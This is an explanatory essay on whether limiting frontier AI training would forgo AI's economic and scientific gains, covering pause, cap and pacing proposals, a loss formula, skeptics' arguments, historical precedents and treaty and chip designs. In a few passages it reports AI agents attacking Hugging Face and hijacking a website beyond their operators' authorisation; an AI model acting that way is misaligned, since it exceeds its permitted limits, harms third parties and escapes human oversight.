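# What AI's economic and scientific gains show about the cost of restraining it

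## What a limit on AI would forgo, and how it is counted

Governments and AI companies spent much of 2026 debating whether to restrain frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Restraint means any binding limit on developing more capable AI. By December, frontier models were solving complex, multistep problems on their own, and some had carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

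The case for restraining AI rests on its dangers, and much of the case against restraint rests on the benefits it would forgo. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the company's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman credit AI with faster scientific discovery, new businesses, help in finding treatments and stronger cyber defence. The more of this a limit would forgo, the stronger the argument of people who doubt restrictive regimes (the skeptics), and the weaker that of the regimes' advocates. AI's gains so far are evidence of what a future limit would forgo, but the two quantities are different, and estimating one from the other requires a few distinctions.

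### Training, inference and diffusion

Companies train a frontier model in stages. The first, pretraining, is a very large computation that adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model predicts its training data well. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes pretraining as the slowest and most expensive part of the work, and the part in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Further training then shapes the model's skills and behaviour. Frontier training is the computation that produces a new, more capable frontier model. Fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model to a narrower job, usually takes far less computation.

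Inference is running an existing model, as when someone types a question and the model computes an answer. It differs enough from training that the two could run on different chips. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed chips that would run existing models efficiently but be of no practical use for training new ones. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explain in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that the design would restrict certain on-chip operations that training requires.

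Diffusion is the spread of an existing technology through firms, professions and countries, as when a tax office starts sorting its post with a two-year-old model. The office has to run the model and probably do a good deal of reorganising, but nobody has to train a new frontier model. Most of the limits under discussion apply to training, so the gains lost to a limit could be much smaller than the total value of AI.

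### Pause, cap and pacing

A pause is a halt to frontier training for a fixed or open-ended period. An open letter of March 2023 called for a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Fithian and Holliday have in mind a pause of about ten years. Senator Bernie Sanders demanded a pause on advanced AI development in a Senate speech on 2 December 2026, according to Mint's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI A National Emergency On U.S. Senate Floor* (2026).

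A binding cap is an enforceable ceiling on a model's capability or on its training compute, the amount of computation used to train it. The ceiling can be fixed, as in a bill described in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026), which would permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human-level intelligence. Altman and Brockman instead propose limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, and these could rise as safety techniques improve and human capabilities grow. Their proposal would be a binding cap only if someone enforced it. They would measure capability partly by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text.

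Pacing means deliberately slowing frontier AI progress without stopping it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, says explicitly in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that he does not mean a halt to training. He wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have. Daniel Eth, quoted in thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compares a pause to braking, and pacing to choosing not to bolt a rocket engine onto the car.

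In practice the categories overlap. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from a forecasting group, defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a given capability appear. Its first option is a temporary pause, during which companies would have to spend all their compute on inference for outside customers. Amodei now wants regulators to be able to block models that cross certain capability thresholds without matching progress on safety, which amounts to a cap that is lifted once the safeguards are in place. The cost of a measure depends less on its label than on how much frontier progress it stops and for how long.

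### The debate up to December 2026

In July employees of the frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,386 signatories. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that pacing AI development would need, because society "may need the option to buy time". They did not ask anyone to slow down. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the tools were for use if slowing ever became necessary.

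Amodei went further in September and said companies must slow down, because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to target. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. In the same month, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what Altman and Brockman later called "a real competitive cost".

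On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because of the size of the benefits. Altman and Brockman published their proposal for limits on superintelligence within hours.

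In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) count three serious bills in Congress on frontier AI, all of which would let the federal government block dangerous models. President Trump, however, has bristled at anything that might hinder the industry, according to AP, and the accord he signed with company heads in September is voluntary. Legislators who vote on a binding limit will have to form some view of the benefits it would forgo.

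### Forgone benefit is a difference between two futures

Suppose frontier training stops on some date for two years. The forgone benefit is the benefit people would obtain after that date without the stop, minus the benefit they would obtain with it.

People keep a realized gain, one they have already obtained and can measure, whether or not AI is limited. If a laboratory found a useful compound last year with the help of an AI model, it will still have the compound after a pause that starts tomorrow, and normally the model as well. It may lose the next compound, but only if finding that compound takes a better model than the ones that exist. The first compound is therefore evidence about the forgone benefit, sometimes good evidence, but it isn't an instance of it. To estimate the forgone benefit from realized gains, someone has to argue that similar gains would have kept coming, and that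 they would have come from new frontier models rather than from wider or cleverer use of the old ones.

The size of the difference also depends on what the restrained world may still do. Charlie_Guthmann (2026), having seen no great analysis of the question, asked in a September web forum post, *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, how much growth in GDP and in capabilities would fall over one year, five years or more if frontier training stopped but the weights of the best existing models were public. In this scenario, teams could fine-tune the models with perhaps a hundredth of the original training compute a year. They could also improve the software around the models, build new workflows and companies, and run data centres more efficiently. The post gives no estimate, but it sets up the comparison correctly because it starts from what could continue.

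That list is generous, since a pause need not make any weights public. A pause could also be harsher. AI Futures Project warns that an international pause without preparation might require each country to shut down most of its AI chips for a while. That would cut into inference, and it is the only case in which people would directly lose benefits they already have.

An estimate must describe the world without a limit with the same care. Development there would still be interrupted at times, as it was when OpenAI and Anthropic both held back training though no law required it. A law requiring a delay that the companies would have made anyway would forgo nothing extra. Development without a limit could also go badly, which is why advocates want one. An estimate that compares a pause with a future free of accidents omits the harm that the pause might prevent.

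### Late, or lost for good

When a benefit is delayed, some people never receive it. Amodei mentions in his September essay that his father died of a disease that was cured just a few years afterwards. If such a cure is delayed, later patients still get it, but no later progress can help those who died in the interval. If a treatment would save a given number of people each year and a pause holds it up by two years, twice that number die for lack of it.

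By contrast, a pause only delays most economic benefits. A firm that gets a better model two years late loses two years of the extra output, but has the benefit from then on. Under a permanent cap, everyone loses for good any benefits that lie above the ceiling and can't be had by other means. Estimates of the losses from restraint should therefore count money and lives separately, and should not treat a two-year pause as if it were a ban.

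### A formula for the economic loss

For the part that shows up as economic output, a short formula gives the order of magnitude:

yearly loss after a pause, as a share of output ≈ a × d × T

The letter *a* stands for the percentage points AI would add to output each year if nobody limited it. The letter *d* is training dependence, the share of AI's future benefits that needs new frontier training, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). *T* is the length of the pause in years.

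Suppose AI raises output by *a* percent in an ordinary year, and a share *d* of that gain needs new frontier models. During a pause that share stops, while the rest continues as existing models spread and people learn to use them. Output is then about *a* × *d* percent lower after one year than it would have been without the pause, and about *a* × *d* × *T* percent lower after *T* years. Once training resumes, output grows at the same rate as it would have without the pause, so the gap stays the same. With made-up values of 1 for *a*, one half for *d* and two years for *T*, the economy would be 1 percent smaller than otherwise in every later year.

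This is consistent with the idea of delay. The restrained economy eventually reaches each level of output, but in any given year it still lacks the improvements that the pause held up. The formula leaves out the loss during the pause itself, when the gap is still opening. That loss is half of *a* × *d* × *T*², in percent of one year's output. The formula also adds percentages, although growth compounds. This makes little difference while the product is small, but when the product reaches 50 percent, the true gap is closer to 39 percent.

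The formula also works for pacing if *T* counts only the time lost to the slowdown, so running the frontier at half speed for two years loses about as much as a one-year pause. It does not work for a permanent cap, because *T* has no end and the loss keeps growing for as long as better models would have added anything. For Anthropic's six weeks, *T* is roughly 0.12 years, but the loss to the economy should be far smaller than even that figure suggests, because Anthropic's competitors carry on.

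Estimates of what a limit on AI would forgo depend mostly on two assumptions, that progress resumes at its old speed and that nobody catches up on what they missed. Neither is reliable. According to UA.News, Anthropic has continued smaller-scale research during its delay, which Amodei expects to make up some of the lost time, though by no means all. But Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Those employees are not accumulating ideas for the next model. AI Futures Project expects that companies under an inference-only rule might generate training data for later use. It also warns that a long international agreement could leave a great deal of compute idle, and that progress could be very fast once the agreement dissolved.

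A rebound of this kind shrinks the yearly loss after the pause, but it also brings back some of the danger that safety advocates wanted the pause to reduce. Advocates who count on fast catch-up to keep the loss from a pause small have to accept that risk. Progress may also restart more slowly than before if investors leave and research teams scatter, in which case the gap keeps widening after the pause ends.

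The formula also treats *a* and *d* as constants, which they probably aren't. *Pacing the Frontier* says there is a real risk that capabilities will accelerate sharply once AI automates AI research. If economic benefits accelerated too, a value of *a* taken from the past few years would be too low for the years of a pause. Training dependence very likely rises with the length of the pause, because firms still have plenty to do with existing models in the first year but may have done most of it by the tenth.

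Even so, the letters are useful for sorting out who disagrees with whom. Disputes about how much faster people work with AI, and whether the time they save ever shows up in national output, are about *a*. Skeptics who think the gains are decisive against restrictive regimes need *a* to be large and *d* to be well above zero, though they argue for the second less often. Advocates who hold that society can keep the gains while limiting frontier training are claiming only that *d* is low. This claim is called separability, and it can be true however large *a* is. Arguments over whether a specialised system or a general-purpose frontier model made a given discovery also bear on *d*. A third group doubts that past gains reveal much about either number for models that nobody has built.

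Legislators can write *T* into the law, but it remains uncertain because they may extend a temporary limit and rivals may cut it short. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted alone, so a purely American pause could last a year or so at most, while an international one could last for years and perhaps decades.

Some of the disputes are about things that a share of output does not measure, such as whether a limit leaves defenders weaker against attackers who ignore it, or whether the loss falls on rich countries or poor ones. It also leaves out the patients who die waiting and the chance of catastrophe that the limit was meant to reduce.

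## The case that accumulating gains rule out restrictive regimes

Skeptics of restrictive regimes treat the gains so far as the start of a long series. A legislator who votes for a binding limit gives up the later gains, and the better the early ones look, the harder that vote is to justify. Written out as premises, the argument runs:

1. People can already observe AI's benefits, and the benefits are growing.
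2. The benefits come from the same general progress that restraint would stop.
3. The harms that restraint is supposed to prevent are still conjectural.
4. Governments find it hard to lift a restraint once they have imposed it.
5. So each new gain raises the bar that a restrictive regime must clear.

Few skeptics defend every step. Matthew Barnett, who co-founded the AI start-up Mechanize, covers more of the ground than most.

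### Electricity in 1880

People who want to pause AI often say they favour technology and growth and are making a single exception. Barnett thinks this exception will become harder to defend as AI accounts for more of the economy. Simple growth models predict that AI able to substitute for human labour would raise growth rates at least tenfold. AI would then drive most innovation, and stopping it would come close to stopping technology in general. He compares a pause today with a pause on electricity in 1880, when electricity was one technology among many but most others would soon depend on it.

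If a coding assistant, a drug-discovery tool and a household robot all draw on the same advances, a law can't easily stop dangerous work without hindering the rest. Limits on the supply of AI chips, for instance, would also raise costs for robotics teams, which use the chips to run simulations that generate part of their training data.

The strength of Barnett's comparison depends on what a pause would stop. Edison's first central power station in New York opened in 1882, so a pause in 1880 would have come before there was much electrical technology to spread. Hundreds of millions of people already use AI models. Halting frontier training now looks more like halting the design of bigger generators in 1900, when existing plants could have kept running and electricians could still have wired the remaining towns. That would have done little harm over two years but a great deal over fifty, so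 the comparison is much stronger against a permanent cap than against a short pause.

### A billion lives

Barnett argues that if a pause set back major medical discoveries by a decade, the delay could contribute to the premature deaths of around a billion people alive today. The discoveries he means include cures for ageing and ways to radically extend healthy life.

About 62 million people die each year from all causes, or about 620 million in a decade. For a decade-long pause to cause a billion deaths, annual deaths would have to rise to 100 million, which could happen later this century as the population grows and ages, and the delayed treatments would have to be able to prevent practically all of them. The pause would also have to delay medicine by its full length, with none of the missing progress coming from existing models or ordinary research.

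The argument still holds if the number is far below a billion. If better AI led to treatments that prevented one death in a hundred, they would save about 620,000 people a year, and a two-year delay would result in more than 1.2 million additional deaths. That is a serious objection to a pause, even for someone who thinks curing ageing is unrealistic.

Barnett also does not give human survival absolute priority. He argues that major technologies have always destroyed what some people thought of as the world, as farming did for hunter-gatherers. He would accept such a loss again for the gains, although he expects people and AIs to coexist peacefully. Readers who value human survival more highly than he does can accept his estimate of the medical harm a pause would do and still want one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has built a formal model of timing around this trade-off.

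### Concrete benefits, speculative harms

The claim that AI's benefits are solid and its dangers speculative predates today's chatbots. In *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, a report from a Washington think tank, Castro and McLaughlin (2019) contrast two principles. Under the precautionary principle, the government limits the use of a possibly harmful innovation until the people proposing it prove it safe. Under the innovation principle, which they prefer, the government encourages new technology by default and regulates case by case, where the potential harm is more than minor and markets, courts and existing laws are unlikely to deal with it. They write that "speculative concerns should not hold back concrete benefits". The benefits they cite include fraud detection, new metal alloys and software that analysed lung biopsies faster and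 more accurately than a top pathologist.

They make one large concession, that precaution makes sense for nuclear power because a mistake can be catastrophic. So they have no objection in principle to restraining a sufficiently dangerous technology, and what matters is whether AI is one. They offer little support for the view that it isn't. They quote two technologists who ridicule the idea of a runaway machine, one of whom says that an AI scientist is as likely to build Skynet, the rogue computer of the *Terminator* films, as someone is to build the space station out of Lego by accident. The bans they criticise are also on uses of AI, such as facial recognition and delivery robots, which a limit on frontier training would not restrict.

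McGinnis (2010), a law professor, is more careful in *Accelerating AI*. He thinks the fear that AI threatens human existence rests on a confusion. Animals put their own welfare first because evolution favored those that did, and since AI has no such history, he sees no reason to assume that it will seek power. It might be indifferent to people, but he expects programmers to fix indifference more easily than malevolence. Still, he does not rule out that some line of research could produce a will to power, for example one in which versions of an AI advance by defeating other versions.

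McGinnis doesn't call the benefits certain either, and warns that false perceptions of risk could delay or prevent them. One of those benefits is the ability to analyse the dangers of other technologies, such as nanotechnology and biotechnology, so a country that held AI back would also understand those dangers less well. He wants the government to fund research into "friendly AI" through peer-reviewed grants. He rejects a ban because nobody could verify it. Building a nuclear bomb takes substantial infrastructure, he argues, while AI research "can be done in a garage". That argument is much weaker now, because frontier training takes data centres that draw as much power as a city, and inspectors could find those.

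*Cochrane's Law* summarises an essay by the economist John Cochrane, who would wait to regulate AI until people have experience of its effects and drawbacks. An op-ed carried by ArcaMax adds that people can find and fix a technology's problems only by using it, so a pause would delay that work too. This argument is persuasive for small, gradual harms that can be repaired, but it offers little help with harms that nobody survives or that nobody can reverse.

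Skeptics also point to failed predictions. Reason (2023) listed several in response to that year's open letter, including a forecast by S. Dillon Ripley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, that three quarters of animal species would be extinct before 2000. Bad forecasts are a fair reason to ask for evidence, but any forecast of human extinction on such a list must have failed, because nobody would be alive to record a correct one.

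*Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*, from Homeland Security News Wire, reports that OpenAI's agents hacked another company and hijacked a public website in 2026, so AI systems have now caused harm by escaping their operators' control. Catastrophe is still a forecast. Day (2026), in *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown*, reports that Amodei thought the agents had done minimal damage but that a more capable swarm could be catastrophic.

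Many scholars of regulation think a forecast can justify a law when a technology carries a nontrivial risk of catastrophe, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and security. They recommend a maximin strategy, which means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, go further and argue that international law obliges states to act before the science is settled. They recall the small island states that pressed for climate action in the early 1990s. A diplomat from one of those states said of conclusive proof, "The proof, we fear, will kill us."

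Maximin ignores how likely each outcome is, a weakness that skeptics can exploit. A pause also has bad worst cases, such as a pandemic that better AI would have stopped, so maximin favours restraint only if the worst case without a limit is clearly worse than the worst case with one.

### Washington, and the replies to Amodei

President Trump rejected the slowdown that Amodei called for in September 2026. "Whoever wins AI wins," he said, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. He has also called attempts to limit AI part of a "sick conspiracy", according to a headline linked from The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late* (2026). He says he worries that the United States would lose ground to China. This argument is about who gets the gains, and it would be much weaker if China slowed down too. So far China is no keener on a slowdown, and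 Alberto reports that Xi Jinping dismissed Amodei's proposal as a "Cold War playbook".

Anthropic's Mythos model, known for its hacking skills, rattled Vice President Vance in the spring, according to Pethokoukis (2026) in *AI needs a report card, not a Washington permission slip*. Pethokoukis, who writes in favour of faster growth, thought Mythos had changed the political debate but not which policy was right.

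Blaze Media's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) replies directly to Amodei. In 2019, when Amodei was research director at OpenAI, the company withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of fake news, impersonation and spam. The feared disaster didn't happen, researchers kept building, and later systems did useful work in medicine and mathematics. Blaze Media wants legislators to demand evidence for the next round of warnings, and suspects that common standards would protect large companies, which can afford to comply.

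The GPT-2 episode is decent evidence that AI developers have raised the alarm too early, but it does little to show that caution is very harmful. OpenAI released the full model about nine months after announcing it, and nobody has shown that the delay did much harm.

Other replies had little to do with lost benefits. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to leaving the decision to Amodei and his industry, but considers an unregulated race the worst arrangement. The economics column in The Irish Times calls slowing down rational when risks are unknown, perhaps huge and hard to contain. Even some enthusiasts for fast progress supported pacing. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, sums up the reasoning as "slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". If he is right, some pacing could bring the benefits sooner.

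### Whether restraint can be lifted

Skeptics worry that temporary limits would become permanent. Barnett expects a pause to require so much coercion and surveillance that it would be more burdensome than the controls on nuclear weapons, and he fears that it would permanently expand the state's powers. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that the response to technology is a larger danger than the technology itself, because governments that rush to regulate something new may give up the law's durability and equal application.

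Japan's nuclear industry supports the skeptics' view. Ten years after the 2011 Fukushima accident, most of the reactors the country had shut down were still not running. On the other hand, biologists agreed in 1974 to suspend certain experiments with recombinant DNA, and lifted most of the suspension after a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, once they had drafted safety guidelines. But their restriction was self-imposed, like OpenAI's on GPT-2. A statute or treaty is likely to last longer because it creates an agency and, usually, some companies that profit from the rules. An expiry date in the law would help, but legislators can renew the law.

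### What earlier restraint cost

Economists have measured some of the costs of restraint in other fields, and these studies are the best evidence the skeptics have.

After Fukushima, Japan replaced nuclear power with fossil fuels, and electricity prices rose more in some regions than in others. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi (2019) used those differences to estimate how much people cut their electricity use and how many more died in very cold weather as a result. They found at least 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in Japan's 21 largest cities, which hold 28 percent of the population. By comparison, the evacuation after the accident killed about 1,230 people.

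Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, studied a rice genetically modified to supply vitamin A, a lack of which can blind and kill children. They treated approval as an irreversible decision under uncertainty, so that a government gains something by waiting for more information. They calculated that waiting made sense only if India's government saw approval as costing at least 199 million dollars a year. They estimated that India lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life over a decade because of the delay. This assumes that farmers could have been growing the rice since the early 2000s, which critics dispute.

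*An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Sam Peltzman, 1973) examines a 1962 US law that required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. Peltzman used the pattern of earlier years to predict how many new drugs would have appeared without the law, and the actual number was less than half his prediction. Even after counting the money patients saved on ineffective drugs as a benefit, he estimated that their net loss was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on all their spending on medicines.

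Of the three, Peltzman's study is the closest analogy to a limit on frontier training, since it estimates the loss of products that nobody had yet invented. Japan switched off plants that were already running, which would be like switching off existing AI models, and most proposals for restraint would not do that. Golden Rice was an invention that governments kept from its users, so it is a closer analogy to rules on deployment. The study of Japan's closure also compares the deaths it caused with those from the accident that had already happened. Whether the closure was a mistake depends on the accidents it might have prevented, which the study doesn't estimate.

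The evidence is also skewed because when caution prevents a disaster, there is usually nothing to count, so the measured cases are mostly ones in which caution looks harmful. The 1962 drug law itself followed the thalidomide scandal, in which a sedative caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. The United States avoided most of the harm because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, had refused to approve the drug without better evidence of its safety. Homeland Security News Wire cites the Boeing 737 Max as a case of too little caution, in which Boeing hid the plane's limitations under pressure to catch up with Airbus, and people died as a result. Leaded petrol and asbestos are other examples.

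The skeptics' evidence still has some value. *Radical Optionality*, which discusses their case for leaving AI largely unregulated, concedes that governments have often found it hard to write rules for new technologies that help more than they hurt. It is reasonable to expect a restrictive AI regime to do more harm than intended. But studies of rice, medicines and power prices can't show how much a society should give up to avoid a catastrophe, and Castro and McLaughlin exempt catastrophic technologies from their rule.

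### Whether each gain raises the bar

A new gain makes restrictive regimes harder to justify only if it makes further gains seem more likely and those further gains would require better models.

If a model that finds drugs faster is also better at breaking into computers, its expected benefits and harms have both gone up, and skeptics of restrictions need a reason to think the benefits rose more. Some argue that limits would deprive defenders of useful tools. A paper quoted in *AI acceleration* argues that faster progress usually improves humanity's chances of long-term survival.

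Some advocates of restraint see large benefits as a reason for caution. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky argues that the more valuable the future could be, the stronger the reason not to gamble with it. He would consider it a great tragedy if humanity never built smarter-than-human minds, but he expects that rushing to build them would destroy the benefits along with everything else.

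The argument is weakest when a gain comes from an old model. If a hospital gets better results next year from a system trained two years ago, AI has become more valuable, but the case against limiting frontier training is no stronger. It may even be weaker, because the hospital could have made the same improvement during a pause.

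## The case that the gains can be kept while frontier training is limited

Advocates of restraint can point to many cases like that hospital. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, argues that companies could stop building anything more powerful tomorrow and everyone could go on using today's models exactly as before. Many people who hear about slowing AI down, she says, instead imagine someone unplugging ChatGPT. She thinks today's models alone could still transform science, medicine and the economy.

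The separability claim is that AI's gains can be kept while frontier training is limited. Some of today's gains come from general-purpose models that already exist, and others from narrow scientific systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins and took a tiny fraction of the computation that goes into a frontier model. Many of the gains still to come depend on wider use of existing technology. The blog Continuations estimates that businesses are years away from absorbing what current models can do, and concludes that all developers would be better off if they slowed down together. Their investors may disagree. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic alone entered compute agreements worth up to 517 billion dollars in the eleven months to August 2026, which is a bet on rapid progress. But an investor's loss is a forgone benefit only to the extent that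 customers would have gained from the better models.

Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes a 2023 debate whose participants had in mind a ban on frontier models, for example those trained with more compute than GPT-4. Smaller models and new uses could continue, perhaps under a regulator like the one that approves medicines. Every measured gain came from a model that already existed, but that observation is the weak point of the case, because it would have supported a pause in any earlier year.

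If governments had imposed that ban, people would have spent years finding more uses for GPT-4, as separability predicts, but nobody would have trained the much larger models that followed. AI would still have improved beyond GPT-4's level. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, is much better at mathematics than GPT-4 was, and training it took only about a fifth of GPT-4's estimated compute. Better algorithms would have kept producing gains within the compute limit, and in time they would have made dangerous capabilities possible within it too. Anyone who designs a limit has to decide how to handle these algorithmic improvements.

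### A ceiling on training compute

The most detailed design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty measures training in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform.

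Everyone could keep running existing models. New training runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal, runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The ceiling is low, since training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that much compute and training gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, took about five times. Companies could keep using both models but could not train similar ones by the same methods.

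The draft also forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen of these Nvidia data-centre chips cost about half a million dollars in 2025. Reaching the ceiling with them would take roughly two to five years, depending on how efficiently they ran, so a cluster of that size is fairly harmless. Many university clusters are larger, and their owners would have to accept monitoring.

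A limit on compute would not restrain AI capabilities for long without a limit on research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a lab training at the ceiling could match DeepSeek-R1 after about 15 months, and after a little over four years it could match a model trained with a hundred times the permitted compute. So the treaty would also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable. Governments would interview researchers, and inspectors would check that training runs in the monitored band used only approved methods. The treaty would exempt safe, application-specific work such as self-driving cars, and its drafters hope for "negligible collateral damage outside of AI".

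Skeptics have good reason to doubt that the damage would be negligible. ESM3, a model that designs new proteins, took slightly more than 10^24 FLOP to train in 2024, just over the ceiling. It is a transformer, like the networks behind chatbots, and a better way of training transformers on proteins may well work on text. Someone would have to decide whether a paper describing such a method was biology or AI. The exemption might cover ESM3, but the drafters also worry about biological weapons, so officials could hesitate to approve a protein model. Even a smaller protein model, in the monitored band, could use only methods that inspectors had already accepted.

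Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would give up beneficial capabilities. They want it to last until researchers can reliably make advanced AI do what people intend, which might take decades. They think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but still not be enough. The longer a pause lasts, the more of AI's gains depend on new training, so the claim that the gains can be kept can't justify a halt that long. The drafters' main argument is that many experts put the chance of future AI causing human extinction at around 10 percent, a risk the drafters consider unacceptable.

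### Chips that can run models but not train them

The plan for inference-only chips that Fithian and Holliday helped write is called the hardwired pause. In an article carried by Mint, they and the economist Barry Eichengreen explain that factories would switch to the new chips and owners would gradually retire the older ones. How long the pause could last depends partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

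Some of the new chips could have a single approved model built permanently into their circuits. Such chips already exist, but they are a poor investment while new frontier models appear every few months. A pause would remove that drawback and could make existing models cheaper to run, which might speed up diffusion. Scientists who needed to train a model could apply to "scientific preserves", internationally governed sites where they could openly use training-capable chips for declared research.

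The obvious objection is that approved models become outdated. A model frozen in 2026 has no information about a drug approved in 2028 unless the user supplies it. Attaching documents works well enough for facts, but less well for a new programming language or a newly discovered way of tricking the model, where a developer would normally train the model further. Most fine-tuning uses the same operations as other training, so a chip that blocks those operations also blocks much of the cheap adaptation that separability depends on. It would also prevent the training of most narrow scientific models. That work would have to move to the preserves, and how much science could continue under a hardwired pause would depend on how large they were and whom they admitted. Eichengreen and his co-authors say only that it could be possible to construct such preserves.

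They also acknowledge that the owners of frontier models could become "privileged monopolists" unless regulation stopped them from exploiting their position. If nobody may train a rival, the owner of the best approved model can raise its price without fear of new competitors. Some customers would then go without the benefits of a model that already exists. Full monopoly seems unlikely, since several companies have models of similar quality and some good ones are open-weight. But regulators would have to approve the open-weight models too, and the companies that own the closed ones would have a strong reason to lobby against it.

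### When the existing models are dangerous

These plans assume that the models people keep are safe to keep. Peter Barnett (2026) makes this explicit in *The Closing Window*, where inference can stay unrestricted only while no catastrophically dangerous model exists. He counts as catastrophically dangerous any model that could substantially help to develop a directly harmful one, or that someone could modify to do so. (Peter Barnett co-authored the MIRI treaty and is not Matthew Barnett, who argues against a pause.)

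Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. A government may also have no way to prove to its rivals that it has deleted every copy. Once a dangerous model existed, inspectors would therefore have to watch small clusters as well as large ones. If governments did not trust the monitoring, they might as a last resort switch off their chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm it. People would then lose the gains they already have. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) also lists the power to limit inference among those authorities may need.

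Some 2026 models may already meet Barnett's definition. Rodriguez reports that testers told OpenAI they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. She also says AI now helps build the next generation of AI. If Astra counts as dangerous, advocates who want to keep today's gains must either accept monitoring of how people use it or return to older models and give up whatever Astra added. MIRI's plan would have required much smaller sacrifices when its researchers published it in November 2025 than it would now.

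Letting people keep using AI chips also makes a pause less stable. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a verified pause between the United States and China in which each side has an incentive to advance secretly. The stock of compute grows even if both comply, so the longer the pause lasts, the less time a secret advance would need to reach the frozen frontier. In the model, halving the cost of monitoring sustains cooperation until about month 32, while doubling it prevents cooperation from the start. Scher and colleagues' treaty is vulnerable to this problem because it lets training-capable chips accumulate in monitored data centres. The hardwired pause largely avoids it, but only by giving up the retraining that such chips allow.

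Some advocates would go further and stop making AI chips. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from the website of the superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, offers first sketches of how governments could do it. Because nobody knows where the dangerous thresholds lie, the sketches come close to ending AI research and development, though monitored chips could still run existing models of low capability. *we need a hardware moratorium now*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls for a halt to new AI chips for training clusters and concedes that the same chips also serve scientific computing, weather modelling and medical imaging. Such plans do little to separate AI's gains from frontier training, because spreading the use of existing AI and applying narrow AI to science both need chips.

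### Quotas for compute

AI Futures Project would let frontier training continue with a small amount of compute. Under one of its options, each frontier company would have to use at least 70 percent of its compute to run models for outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making its models more capable. These figures are examples, and the safety share might start at around 5 percent and rise. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results of their safety research, so if a company used the safety share to improve its models, its competitors would get the improvements too. Companies also could not train on customers' data or buy AI-generated data from outside, because either would let the compute used for customers contribute to training.

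Users would benefit from this rule, since more computing power would go to inference and existing models should become cheaper. New models would still arrive, but later. The rule would, however, put newcomers at a disadvantage. A start-up has no customers until it has trained a model, so it cannot use 70 percent of its compute to serve them, and an established company's 5 percent would come from a far larger fleet. Unless the rule exempted small developers, it would protect the current leaders in much the same way as a fixed list of approved models.

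Another of the group's options restricts which models a company may use for its own AI research, perhaps to those that finished training at least nine months earlier. The public would probably get each new model before the developer's researchers could use it to develop a successor. If AI does little to speed up AI research, the rule would barely slow that research, so people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself have little reason to oppose it.

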